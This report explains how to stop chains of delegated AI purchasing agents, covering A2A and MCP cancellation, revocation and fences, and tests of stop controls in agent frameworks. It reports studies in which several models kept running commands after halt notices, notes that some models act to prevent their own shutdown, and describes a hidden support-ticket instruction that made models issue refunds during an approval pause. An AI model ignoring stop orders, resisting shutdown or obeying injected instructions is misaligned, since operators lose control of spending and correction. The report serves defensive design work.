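# Stopping a chain of delegated AI agents: cancelling queued actions, withdrawing authority and halting outside providers

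## How authority and actions travel down a purchasing chain

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as searching a catalogue or placing an order, and ordinary software carries it out. Businesses have begun to let agents spend money. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* describes corporate cards that let agents pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies within spending limits and merchant restrictions, without an employee typing in payment details. UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement* reports that, on Amazon's marketplace for business software, the buying company sets a budget, a list of product categories and rules for sending some purchases to a person, and the agents buy independently within those limits.

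The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes a live pilot from October 2026 in which an AI agent pays a supplier's invoice. After the buyer approves the invoice, the payments company BILL has its agent, which it has registered with Visa, issue a card payment under controls that match the buyer's approved instruction. Billtrust, which handles payments for suppliers, recognises the agent and admits it to the supplier's payment portal, where the agent completes the payment. The payment involves at least five organisations (the buyer, BILL, Visa, Billtrust and the supplier), and anyone who wanted to stop it halfway would need to know which of them could still act on it.

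In this report, the *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority the chain acts. The *orchestrator* is the agent that receives the principal's task and hands parts of it to others, and a *subagent* is any agent that receives part of a task from another agent. An *outside provider* is a company or agent beyond the principal's technical control that carries out part of the work, such as a supplier, a card processor or a haulier's booking agent. The *delegation chain* is the sequence of hand-overs from the principal to whoever finally acts.

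"Chain" is a slight simplification. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that delegation also branches and merges, so one subagent may be working for several superiors at once. The paper also distinguishes the path of authority from the path of information. For example, a supplier's email asking for payment to a new bank account reaches the agent along the information path. Even if the email is accurate, nobody on the authority path has approved the change.

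### What the chain carries

Passing an instruction down the chain does not in itself grant authority to carry it out. In an example from an article O'Reilly published in June 2026, a payer asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to execute the transfer. The banking agent needs the power to move money, but the others need only a way to show that the request came from someone entitled to make it.

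Most agent software does not work so neatly. Permission usually takes the form of a *token*, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof that the holder may do something. According to the article, when one agent hands work to another, the second agent either reuses the original token, which gives it more power than it needs, or has no token at all, which leaves its part of the work untracked. Both practices make it harder to stop agents later. Withdrawing a token that three agents share cuts off all three, and a subagent that never had its own token has none to withdraw.

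Several proposals from 2026 would issue a separate, narrower grant at each hand-over. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) writes a delegation as a record with six parts:

$$d_k = (u, v, S_k, B_k, T_k, parent_k)$$

Here $u$ hands authority to $v$, for the permitted scope $S_k$, with the budget $B_k$, during the period $T_k$. The last part points back to the grant from which this one descends, and without that pointer it would be hard to find everything that hangs from a grant the principal wants back. A worked example in *AIP* (2026), a proposal for delegation tokens, has a person's system give an orchestrator a token for searching and email, with a budget of 500 cents, a limit on further delegation and a 30-minute life. The orchestrator passes on only the search permission and 100 cents. The general rule in Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, is

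$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

so the agent at position $i$ gets only what its superior's scope and its own role both allow, while the prohibitions from both sides add up.

For purchases, the grant can be a *mandate*, which is a signed, limited authorisation for an agent to buy or pay. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol binds signed mandates to the contents of a transaction and returns receipts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which the BILL pilot uses, instead lets a merchant authenticate the agent.

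Narrowing authority limits what each agent can spend but not the total, so a shared budget needs a further control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each keeps to its limit, but together they buy two. The remedy is to reserve part of the shared limit before each purchase, checking and reserving in one indivisible step so that two agents cannot claim the same remainder. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agent spending, takes a subagent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and charges the parent for everything the subagent spends. Cancelling a purchase during a stop frees the money reserved for it. Unless the budget itself is frozen, any agent that still has authority over it can then spend that money on something else.

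The chain also leaves things behind in other systems, which make it hard to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority after the program that started the work has gone. Their list includes tasks, credentials, queue records, timers, webhooks, reservations, retry records and operations at a provider. In a purchasing chain, a queue record might be a payment waiting for the next batch, and a timer might reorder toner every Monday. A webhook, or callback, lets one system call another when something happens, so a supplier's "item back in stock" message could set off an order weeks after the buyer lost interest. A reservation is a provider's hold on goods or a delivery slot, which a later message can turn into a firm purchase.

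### The life of one action

How much a stop can achieve depends on how far an action has got. *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet* (Park and Siddique, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet's main standards body, would require every agent protocol to define separately how withdrawing authority affects proposed, accepted, executing and completed tasks. For purchases, it helps to add a stage for waiting in a queue and to separate out the moment when money or goods change hands. That gives five stages: proposed, queued, accepted by a provider, committed and settled.

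A proposed action is one that an agent has drafted or chosen but nobody has recorded for execution. Discarding it is enough to stop it, but whoever discards it should check where the draft is stored, because another agent may find a draft in shared storage and send it.

A *queued action* has its own record, and a timer or a separate worker program carries it out when its turn comes, so shutting down the agent that created it does not stop it. Deleting or holding the entry stops the action if this happens before the worker picks it up. A fresh permission check at the moment of execution also works, but many queues have none, so a payment approved on Monday can still go out on Thursday after the approval has been withdrawn. An empty queue does not prove that all the work has stopped. NATS, a message-passing system studied in *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), can report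 no stored or pending messages while work it has already handed out can still publish results downstream.

Once a provider has accepted an action, the provider holds its own record of it, and the principal can no longer delete anything directly. What remains is a *cancel request*, a message asking an agent or service to stop a named task. As Zhou and Zhang put it, withdrawing the requesting agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. This is also the stage at which people lose track. If the connection times out, the buyer may not know whether the provider accepted the order. Withdrawing authority at that moment blocks a second attempt and leaves the first one unexplained, so Zhou and Zhang would keep the money set aside until the provider has confirmed what happened. (Agents make this worse than ordinary software does. A conventional program repeats a failed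 request with the same identifier, which lets the provider spot the duplicate, whereas an agent may rethink the plan, split the order or switch to another tool.)

An action is committed when it passes its *commit point*, the moment after which it takes effect without any further permission check. Withdrawing permission after that point does not stop the action. The commit point can come earlier than people expect. Santos-Grueiro tested this on Kafka, a widely used system for storing and passing on streams of messages. He paused a write request just after it had passed its permission check, withdrew the permission, waited until every server in the test had applied the withdrawal, and then let the request continue. The write still went through, even though the withdrawal was fully in effect for future requests.

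Someone can sometimes still prevent an effect after the commit point. Santos-Grueiro calls the last point at which anyone can do so the "effect frontier". In commerce there is often a gap between the two points, during which revoking a token is useless but asking the provider to stop may work. For example, a warehouse that has accepted a paid order will not check the buyer's authority again, but a person there can still take the box off the lorry if someone rings in time.

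An action is settled once the money or goods have arrived. A payment reaches *settlement finality* when the payment system will no longer reverse it without the recipient's consent. After that, the principal can only seek *compensation*, a new action such as a refund or return that offsets the completed one.

The stages can take very different amounts of time. An instant transfer may go from queue to settlement in seconds, while a delivery booking may stay in the accepted stage for a week. A purchase consists of several actions, such as an order, a payment and a delivery, and each can be at a different stage when the stop comes. There may therefore be no single answer to whether the purchase has gone through.

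### Four things people mean by "stop"

Stopping a process means shutting down a running program. This is quick and prevents the program from starting new actions, but it does not affect what the program has already sent elsewhere. An October 2026 opinion article in Gulf News says that stopping an agent after it has sent a payment instruction to another system may not cancel the instruction, and that the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. The article also cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may need to stop the agents' processes, cut network access, and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

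Cancelling a task means asking whoever is doing it to stop. The common agent protocols treat this as a request to try, and a reply of "cancelled" may mean only that the provider has marked the task as cancelled in its records. An action that takes effect after its task was reported as cancelled is an *orphaned action*.

Withdrawing authority, or *revocation*, means that a service will refuse later uses of a permission or credential. It works only where a component checks those uses. A *gate* is a component outside the agent that checks each action and must admit it before it takes effect. A *fence* is a lasting rule at a gate or provider that refuses every action carrying authority withdrawn before a given point. Both depend on *complete mediation*, meaning that no action can take effect without passing the gate. A fence cannot stop an action that bypasses the gate, such as a purchase made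 with a card number saved on a supplier's website.

Zhu and Wang compared these measures in a small test. A worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then presented the action for execution anyway. When the cancel request was the only measure, the action went through in both runs. It also went through in a run where the controller had withdrawn the authority centrally, so that nobody could issue new permissions under it, but had put no fence at the place of execution. With both central withdrawal and a fence, the system refused the action in both runs. The test used dummy records and no outside provider, and the worker was designed to misbehave, so the test doesn't measure how often real agents do this.

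Reversing an effect differs from cancelling an action because the effect has already happened. Under Santos-Grueiro's definitions, a forbidden payment still counts as having occurred even if it is later refunded. Reversal also requires authority, since someone must be entitled to request the refund or send the goods back. So does cancelling, because providers should not accept cancellations from just anyone. A principal who begins by revoking every credential may therefore lock out the agent that could have cancelled or reversed the actions.

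When most people say that a chain has "stopped", they mean *quiescence*, the state in which a withdrawn authority can no longer cause any new action. None of the four measures guarantees quiescence alone, and a chain can reach it even if no money is returned.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a firm authorises $60,000 of equipment purchases and gives the task to an orchestrator, which passes parts of it to subagents and to an outside agent that arranges deliveries. At 10:00 a person at the firm decides that a supplier looks fraudulent and orders everything under the authorisation to stop. The position at that moment is as follows.

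- (a) The ordering agent, one of the subagents, has drafted a $9,000 order and has not sent it.
- (b) A $12,000 payment is waiting in the firm's own queue, due to go out at 10:05.
- (c) A card issuer has authorised an $8,000 payment, which sets the money aside, but the merchant has not yet captured it, which is the step that claims the money.
- (d) The firm sent $15,000 by instant transfer at 09:58.
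- (e) The outside agent has booked a delivery, with a cancellation fee of $400.
- (f) The same outside agent holds a token, valid until 11:00, that can spend the remaining $16,000.

Items (a) to (d) total $44,000, so the firm's records show $16,000 remaining, even though $9,000 of the total is only a draft. Items (a) and (b) are still inside the firm's own systems, while (c), (d) and (e) involve records that other companies hold. Item (f) is permission for purchases that nobody has proposed yet, rather than an action. An agent the firm does not run holds this permission, which expires in an hour.

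The ordering agent also buys for a second department, under a separate authority that nobody has reason to withdraw. Zhu and Wang analyse this kind of shared worker. Removing it cuts off valid work along with the suspect work, but leaving it unchanged could let an order begun under the withdrawn authority continue in the second department's name.

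## Sending a stop order from agent to agent

When the person at the firm orders a stop at 10:00, the order has to reach agents that run as separate programs, some of them at other companies. It is usually sent as a cancel request, whose main forms are defined by two protocols. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers one agent handing work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent using a tool, such as a payment service or a database. Ghumare (2026) notes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that one agent commonly uses both, accepting work over A2A and calling MCP tools to do it. A stop order may therefore have to change protocols as it passes down the chain.

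### Cancelling a task in A2A

The current version of A2A, 1.0, dates from March 2026. The newest connector in MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026), from November 2, still uses it. The agent that sends the work is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server. When the server takes on a piece of work as a task, it gives the task an ID. From then on the task is active (submitted or working), waiting (for information or for authorisation) or finished (completed, failed, cancelled or rejected). Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a cancellation goes like this:

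1. The client sends a cancel request containing the task's ID.
2. The server checks the client's credentials. If the task doesn't exist, or this client has no right to see it, the server replies that it cannot find the task.
3. If the task is in a state that rules out cancelling, for example because it has finished, the server returns a "not cancelable" error.
4. Otherwise the server tries to stop the task and returns the task's updated state.

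The last step can fail because the work may finish first or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. The client therefore has to read the returned state and, if the task is still working, keep checking it or subscribe to updates.

Both error replies are ambiguous. "Not cancelable" covers tasks that have completed, failed or already been cancelled, so a firm that gets this reply about an order has to look up the task to find out whether the order went through. "Not found" is more ambiguous. Servers should give the same reply whether a task doesn't exist or the client isn't allowed to access it, because otherwise outsiders could use the replies to discover other people's tasks. A server may also reply "not found" when a client repeats a cancel request after the server has cancelled the task and deleted the record.

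If the connection drops, the client can safely resend a cancel request, because several requests have the same effect as one. The specification does not guarantee this for ordinary messages, so resending a message that places an order could place it twice.

The client also needs the task's ID, which the server generates and includes in its reply. By default, the server replies only when the task has finished or is waiting for something, so the ID may arrive too late. A purchasing agent that delegates an hour-long task this way cannot cancel it during that hour unless it finds the task in the server's list. The client can avoid this problem by asking for an immediate reply or a stream of updates. Closing that stream does not stop an A2A task. A server may also answer a simple request directly without creating a task, which leaves nothing to cancel.

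A2A has no command to cancel all tasks at once. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, note that an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one. The list comes in pages of at most 100 tasks, and the client can filter it by only one state at a time. Filtering for "working" would miss waiting tasks. This is risky because an agent waiting for authorisation may resume as soon as it receives the credential, without another message from the client. The operator should therefore go through every unfinished state, then list the tasks again in case agents have created new ones.

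### Cancelling a tool call in MCP

An MCP client normally waits for a tool call to return its result. For a long job, the server can return a task ID instead, and the client checks on the task until it finishes. The protocol's July 28, 2026 version moved this feature into a separate extension and changed how cancellation works (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*).

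Under the specification for the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, the client sends a cancel request with the task's ID. The server's only duty is to reply with an empty acknowledgement, and it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working afterwards, and it may end as completed if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the cancel request, and need not check again. This is sensible for a weather lookup, but a client that does it with a payment loses the ID it needs to find out whether the payment went through. It cannot recover the ID by listing its tasks, because the July version removed the command for doing so. According to Vaswani, safe listing depended on tying tasks to an authorised client, and the redesigned protocol no longer has sessions that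 could do this. The previous version, from November 2025, returned the task's state in reply to a cancel request, so clients now get less information when they cancel.

A "cancelled" status doesn't prove that the tool stopped. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Tasks* guide for the official C# toolkit, the toolkit's built-in process marks a task as cancelled and only then signals the tool to stop. MCP's rules also forbid a finished task from changing state, so if the tool completes a payment anyway, the record still reads "cancelled" and the payment is an orphaned action. A "completed" status doesn't prove success either, because MCP also uses it for tool calls that returned an error. To learn whether a purchase happened, the client needs the tool's result and preferably the provider's record.

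### Whether the task has left the building

The *CancelTask* page from Anduril, a US defence technology company, describes how the company's task-management software handles a request to cancel a task. If the software has not yet sent the task to an agent, it cancels the task at once, and the cancellation is final. If it has sent the task, it passes the request to the agent, which must either end the task or attach a "rejected" error with a message explaining why it cannot.

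Anduril's software can guarantee that an order is cancelled only while the order is still queued. After that, cancelling depends on the agent's cooperation, as it does in A2A and MCP, although in Anduril's software a refusal comes with a reason. For a purchase, the guarantee ends roughly between the queued and accepted stages. An orchestrator that kept its outgoing orders in its own queue could give the principal the same guarantee about any order still there.

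Anduril also lets a cancel request carry its own delivery deadline. The deadline for delivering the original task has usually passed by the time anyone wants to cancel it, so the cancel request needs a separate one. In a purchasing chain, a cancellation that arrives after the goods have shipped may be useless, so the sender needs to know when to give up on it and telephone the supplier.

### Getting past the first agent

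In both A2A and MCP, a cancel request names one task on one server. If the agent on that server has handed part of the work to another agent, that part is a separate task with its own ID, usually on another server. A2A's definition of the cancel operation has no step for passing the request on, although the specification does describe how a request for authorisation passes back up the chain. As Ghumare explains in the second part of the guide, an agent that needs permission can set its task to waiting, and its client, if that is also an agent, can do the same with its own task, until the request reaches someone who can answer it. Agent Client Protocol's *request cancellation* page does show an agent passing a cancellation on, but as an optional step.

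Suppose the firm gives its orchestrator a task, T1. The orchestrator gives the delivery work to a logistics agent (T2), which asks a haulier's agent to book a lorry (T3).

At 10:00 the firm cancels T1. The orchestrator finds T2 in its records and sends a cancel request to the logistics agent. The logistics agent's software stops its own model, marks T2 as cancelled and replies, but it does not send a cancel request for T3. The orchestrator sees that T2 is cancelled and marks T1 as cancelled, so the firm sees no sign of a problem. At 10:04 the haulier's agent books the lorry.

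The firm cannot easily repair this, because it has no ID for T3. If it asked the haulier's server for a list of tasks, the server would return only those the firm is allowed to see, which would leave out T3 because it belongs to the logistics agent. The firm may not even know that the haulier is involved, since A2A lets agents keep their internal plans and tools private. Killing the logistics agent's process could make things worse, because that process may hold the only copy of T3's ID.

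A stop order does not always stop delegated work. In the agent framework Agno, the A2A cancel operation does not support remote agents, according to its *Cancel Agent Task* page. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a method for cancelling a task, but developers must write the code that stops the work, according to ADK's *Class A2AAgentExecutor* page. In *Task cancellation propagation*, Allam describes how Trigger.dev, a service for running background tasks, used to cancel only the parent task while its child tasks kept running. It now also cancels children whose results the parent was waiting for, though not always in time. Children that the parent started without waiting still keep running.

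In A2A, a cancel request can also fail to reach a task that no agent is waiting for. If the logistics agent starts T3 and immediately reports T2 as completed, the orchestrator's request to cancel T2 gets a "not cancelable" error. Because T2 is no longer running, the logistics agent may never pass the request on, even though T3 has barely begun. A "not cancelable" reply from an agent in the middle of a chain therefore doesn't show that the work below it has finished.

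On LangChain's developer forum, sudokpr asks in *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents* how a user's click on "cancel" can reach the deepest active agent in a real chain of a supervisor, a sub-agent and a sub-sub-agent, each running as a separate service. The reply lists commands that cancel one run, several named runs or all running ones, and a setting that cancels a run when the client disconnects. Using that setting at every level might let one dropped connection cancel the agents below it, but only if each agent keeps a connection open to the next and every link treats a disconnection as a cancellation, which A2A does not.

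A more dependable design would make each agent responsible for the tasks it delegates. The agent would save each task's ID in durable storage as soon as it received it. When it received a cancel request, it would stop creating new tasks, send a cancel request for each unfinished one, and wait for the answers. It would report its own task as cancelled only when all the tasks below it had finished, and otherwise would list those still open. It would also have to keep the credentials for sending cancel requests until it had sent them. This design depends on every company in the chain building its agent this way, which a principal can't check from outside.

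The problem is much smaller when one program runs all the subagents. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026), in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, built a system in which a manager model directs up to four subagents at a time, each on its own virtual machine, and can cancel a running subtask directly. (Even here there is a catch. Cancelling counts as a change of plan, and in the main experiments the manager could make only ten changes per task. Koh and colleagues set this limit to control planning, so anyone who adapted the system for purchasing would want to exempt cancellations from it.)

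### Stop controls in common agent software

Zhan and colleagues used official documentation and released software to compare the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols. Their own system is designed to stop one branch of a job while the rest continues. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Software | What an operator can cancel | Ways to hold an action back | Work already under way | Recovery |
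|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | One task at a time | None for the operator; an agent may reject a task | The server tries to cancel, with no guarantee | None |
| MCP, July 2026 version | One request or task | The host program confirms tool calls, but consent is advisory | The receiver may ignore the request | None |
| LangGraph | One run, or many at once | Pauses before, during or after a step | The run's worker stops; a tool call may have started | Rollback of saved state; replay of later steps |
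| AutoGen | A run, or the whole runtime | Approval before running code; a handler that can drop messages | Asynchronous tools stop; synchronous tools and the current message finish | Saving and loading state |
| CrewAI | Nothing; only time and iteration limits | A check before each tool call | Human review comes after execution | Checkpoints; replay of later tasks |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, at once or after the current turn | Tool approval; checks on inputs | Asynchronous tools stop at their next pause; synchronous tools continue | Restoring a run or session |
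| Semantic Kernel | A group of agents (experimental), or the whole runtime | A filter on function calls; a handler that can drop messages | Agents that have received a message continue | Snapshots of the process |

A framework can interrupt an asynchronous tool at certain points, but a synchronous tool runs until it finishes. If the tool that pays an invoice is synchronous, cancelling the run in AutoGen or the OpenAI Agents SDK will not stop a payment that has already begun.

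Zhan and colleagues conclude that stopping work already under way mostly depends on the running code responding to the request, and that only killing the process forces it to stop. None of the seven identifies which other agents have acted on a faulty result, such as a fraudulent supplier's quotation that three agents have already read. The recovery features restore the software's state but do not recover money. Replay could also duplicate a purchase, because LangGraph and CrewAI re-run every later step or task from the chosen point, including any that places an order.

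### Whether the model obeys

A2A and MCP deliver a cancel request to the server's software, and the request may never reach the language model. The developer can have the software end the agent's loop, the cycle in which the model picks an action and the software carries it out. Alternatively, the software can add the stop order to the model's conversation and let the model bring the work to a close. This is more orderly, as the agent might cancel its own bookings or report what it has left unfinished, but it depends on the model following the order.

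In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether models obey a halt notice. The agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then summarize the server's health. It chose its own commands but had read-only access. In the halt trials, after its first or second command, the agent received a notice to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials for each way of delivering the notice and 20 with no notice.

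None of the 40 agents that were sent a stop order stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. The delivery route affected only whether they acknowledged the order. All 20 agents that received it as a message mentioned it, typically after they had finished the task, but none of those that received it in command output did.

The result does not hold for all models. Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, running 20 trials per model. GPT-4o-mini again never stopped, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 trials. Gemini completed the whole check in all ten trials without a notice, so it was not just finishing early.

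An agent may be right to ignore a halt notice in command output. Developers try to train models not to follow instructions that turn up in data, because an attacker could put them there. For example, if a supplier's website could halt any visiting agent, it could halt one that was about to buy from a competitor. Ignoring a halt is harder to defend when it arrives as a message in the conversation, where agents normally receive instructions. Agents might take a halt more seriously when they are spending money, but the experiment didn't test this because its task was harmless. The two OpenAI models are also old by now.

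Munirathinam also built the alternative, software around the agent's loop that checks every tool result for the halt notice and ends the loop when it finds one. It stopped all 120 trials across six models on a simulated task. This was expected, since the software does not depend on the model's decision, and the test mainly showed that it worked with each model's way of calling tools. It stopped none of the 60 trials without a halt notice. When the models had to decide for themselves on the same task, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini. The other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials. The agents took a total of 195 further actions after the notice.

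Asking agents not to start worked better. In a separate test, a server showed automated agents a notice refusing them access before they had done any work, and four commercial models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. In a purchasing chain, it may therefore help to tell agents about a banned supplier before they begin an order. But in an earlier, smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its instructions stated that the owner had authorised the work, as an orchestrator's instructions to a buying agent often will.

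Other researchers have found that some models, when told of an impending shutdown, act to prevent it so that they can finish their task.

A firm should therefore not rely on the model to stop itself. Where the firm runs the agent, ending the agent's loop is more reliable, and the firm can message the model first if there is time for a tidy finish. Ordinary software should also keep the list of delegated tasks and send cancel requests down the chain, so that sending them does not depend on the model.

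### Designing agents whose subagents also stop

Researchers have also studied in theory whether agents can be designed so that a stop order holds for the agents they create. They call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) adds that any subagents the agent builds must be corrigible too. The paper considers an agent that has a shutdown button and maximises a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. One proposal adjusts the score so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, but gives it no reason to build subagents that respond to the button. None of the proposals the paper examines meets all its requirements, even in this simplified setting.

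The analysis assumes that the designer chooses the agent's utility function and that the agent builds its own subagents. A purchasing orchestrator mostly uses agents that other companies built, so even a perfectly corrigible orchestrator could pass work to an agent that ignores stop orders.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) studies several agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent may learn from its own or others' interruptions to avoid situations where people interrupt it. If the agents can observe each other's actions, certain conditions on the learning method are enough to prevent this. Those conditions are not enough for agents that learn separately, but such agents can still learn safely if they can detect interruptions and leave the affected experience out of their learning. The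 result applies to agents that learn as they work. A purchasing agent whose model stays fixed learns nothing lasting from a cancelled order, although the problem could return if its developer trained the next model on records of past purchases.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) contains the result closest to a delegation chain. The proposed agent has several separate goals in strict order of priority, and it ranks deferring to people and keeping the off switch usable above its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simple model of a shutdown decision, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The extended guarantee only limits the probability of a violation, and the limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned its goals and how well it plans. It assumes that developers can build agents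 with these goals and can bound the agents' learning and planning errors. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. These results don't let a buyer verify a haulier's booking agent, so for now the buyer has to rely on controls outside the agents.

### The unsent $9,000 order

In the invented example, item (a) is the easiest of the six to stop, because no outside provider has received anything. The firm sends a cancel request for the ordering agent's task under the withdrawn authorisation. A2A cancels one task at a time, so the agent's work for the second department, which has a different task ID, can continue.

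The software around the ordering agent should end the loop for that task rather than ask the model to stop. An agent that ran two or three more commands, as the OpenAI models did in the health-check test, could easily send the order. Once the loop has ended, someone at the firm deletes the draft and any shared copies. If the agent sends the order before the stop request arrives, the firm has to deal with the supplier instead.

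If the request arrives in time, the $9,000 never leaves the firm. Removing the draft raises the unspent amount in the firm's records from $16,000 to $25,000, and the firm needs to freeze that money before another agent spends it.

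## Stop controls in agent software and gates that hold actions back

Agent frameworks usually let developers hold back a running job with a step that waits for a person's approval, a command that cancels the job, or a time limit. A firm that adds an approval step to its purchasing software will expect the software to buy nothing while a request is waiting. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested expectations like this on six open-source frameworks and found that each let an action through in at least one situation where an operator would think the job had stopped.

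Khan sets out four conditions an operator would expect to hold. An action "takes effect" when the tool performs it in the outside world, for example by sending the request that captures a payment. A "gated" action is one the operator wants to control.

1. While the job waits for a person's decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the job pauses and resumes.
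4. After the software has reported the job as cancelled or timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

No framework formally guarantees all these conditions. Khan infers them from the controls' names and documentation. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes its approval feature as pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole job pauses, not just one branch. He calls the failures a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves it to the frameworks' maintainers to say which ones are bugs.

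The main tests use no language model. Each is a small program of ordinary functions, designed to break one condition, that logs when and how often the action takes effect. The results therefore apply to the frameworks regardless of which model a developer runs in them.

### How a purchase gets past the controls

Suppose a job buys a laptop and a software licence on two parallel branches, and the laptop branch stops to ask a manager for approval. The licence branch keeps running and its payment goes out before the manager answers, so the firm has bought the licence even if the manager rejects the whole purchase. Khan calls this a sibling leak. A faster answer would not prevent it, because in every failing test the second action finished before the framework was ready to receive an answer.

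Resuming a paused job can cause a double payment. Suppose one step pays a caterer a $300 deposit and then asks someone to approve the menu. Some frameworks restart a paused step from its beginning, so the software pays the deposit again when the approval arrives. The developer can avoid this by putting the payment in a separate step that finishes before the pause.

Cancelling a job can leave an orphaned action, which keeps running after the framework reports the job as cancelled. For example, if a tool that pays for a hotel room runs on its own thread and the framework cannot interrupt that thread, the tool can still pay the hotel after the cancellation.

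A time limit can fail in much the same way. If a courier booking has a 30-second limit, the software may report a timeout at 30 seconds and the booking may still go through at 34. This can be worse than an orphaned action after a cancellation, because the agent may respond to the timeout by trying again and book a second courier before the first booking goes through.

The table gives Khan's results for the releases he tested, which were current in July 2026.

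| Framework | Acts on a parallel branch during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes with a threaded tool; no with an asynchronous one | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even with an asynchronous tool | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes with a threaded tool | No |
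| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes with a threaded tool; no with an asynchronous one | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes with a threaded tool; no with an asynchronous one | No; it refuses to put a time limit on a synchronous tool |
| CrewAI | Not applicable; a person reviews the action afterwards | Not tested | Yes | It reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect |

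LangGraph (Python) and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program.

The three frameworks that avoid double payments all keep a record of completed work and reuse it when they resume. Cancellation depends on details that an operator is unlikely to know. A developer who moves a payment tool from asynchronous code to a thread, perhaps to make it work with a bank's older software, may unknowingly make the tool impossible to cancel.

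Newer releases may have changed some of these results. Zhan and colleagues' November comparison covers later versions of LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI SDK, and they still found checks before an action only inside the framework's own process. In CrewAI, some errors in these checks let the tool call go ahead.

To find out when the sibling leak happens, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval step and one to three actions. LangGraph works in rounds, running all the steps in a round together. All 577 actions that shared a round with the approval step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval step on its own branch.

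A LangGraph developer can therefore keep a payment from running before approval by placing it after the approval step on the same branch. This is harder when a model chooses at run time which tools to call together.

### How often real agents trigger the leak

A sibling leak can happen only when a model asks for a consequential action at the same time as something else. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they did this. The rate was 14% for GPT-4o, 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4-flash. The rate varied widely by task, and on a compound clean-up task it was 75% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama.

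He then connected live models to LangGraph, using the three tasks most likely to cause trouble and 300 runs per model. Actions took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model issued the two requests together, the action took effect. The same was true when Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 leaks in 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 in 300).

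A firm can't infer from these numbers how often its own approvals will fail. Khan wrote the tasks and chose the riskiest three for the live runs. He also built the workflow with the approval step on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so a leak was close to certain once the model's output included requests for both. The models are also older than today's leading ones.

Khan also looked at τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote. Over 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. In 71 cases where a model requested one or more consequential actions, it never requested a harmless lookup alongside them. Claude never requested two or more consequential actions together, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 cases, which could also let one action through while another waits.

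An agent may be more likely to request two actions at once when a job plainly needs two separate actions. GPT-4o did so in all 500 runs of five such tasks, such as deploying software and notifying a team. On τ-bench, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. Paying a supplier and booking the delivery looks like the same kind of job.

An attacker can also cause this pattern. Khan hid an instruction in a support ticket telling the model to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. All 121 refunds took effect during the pause.

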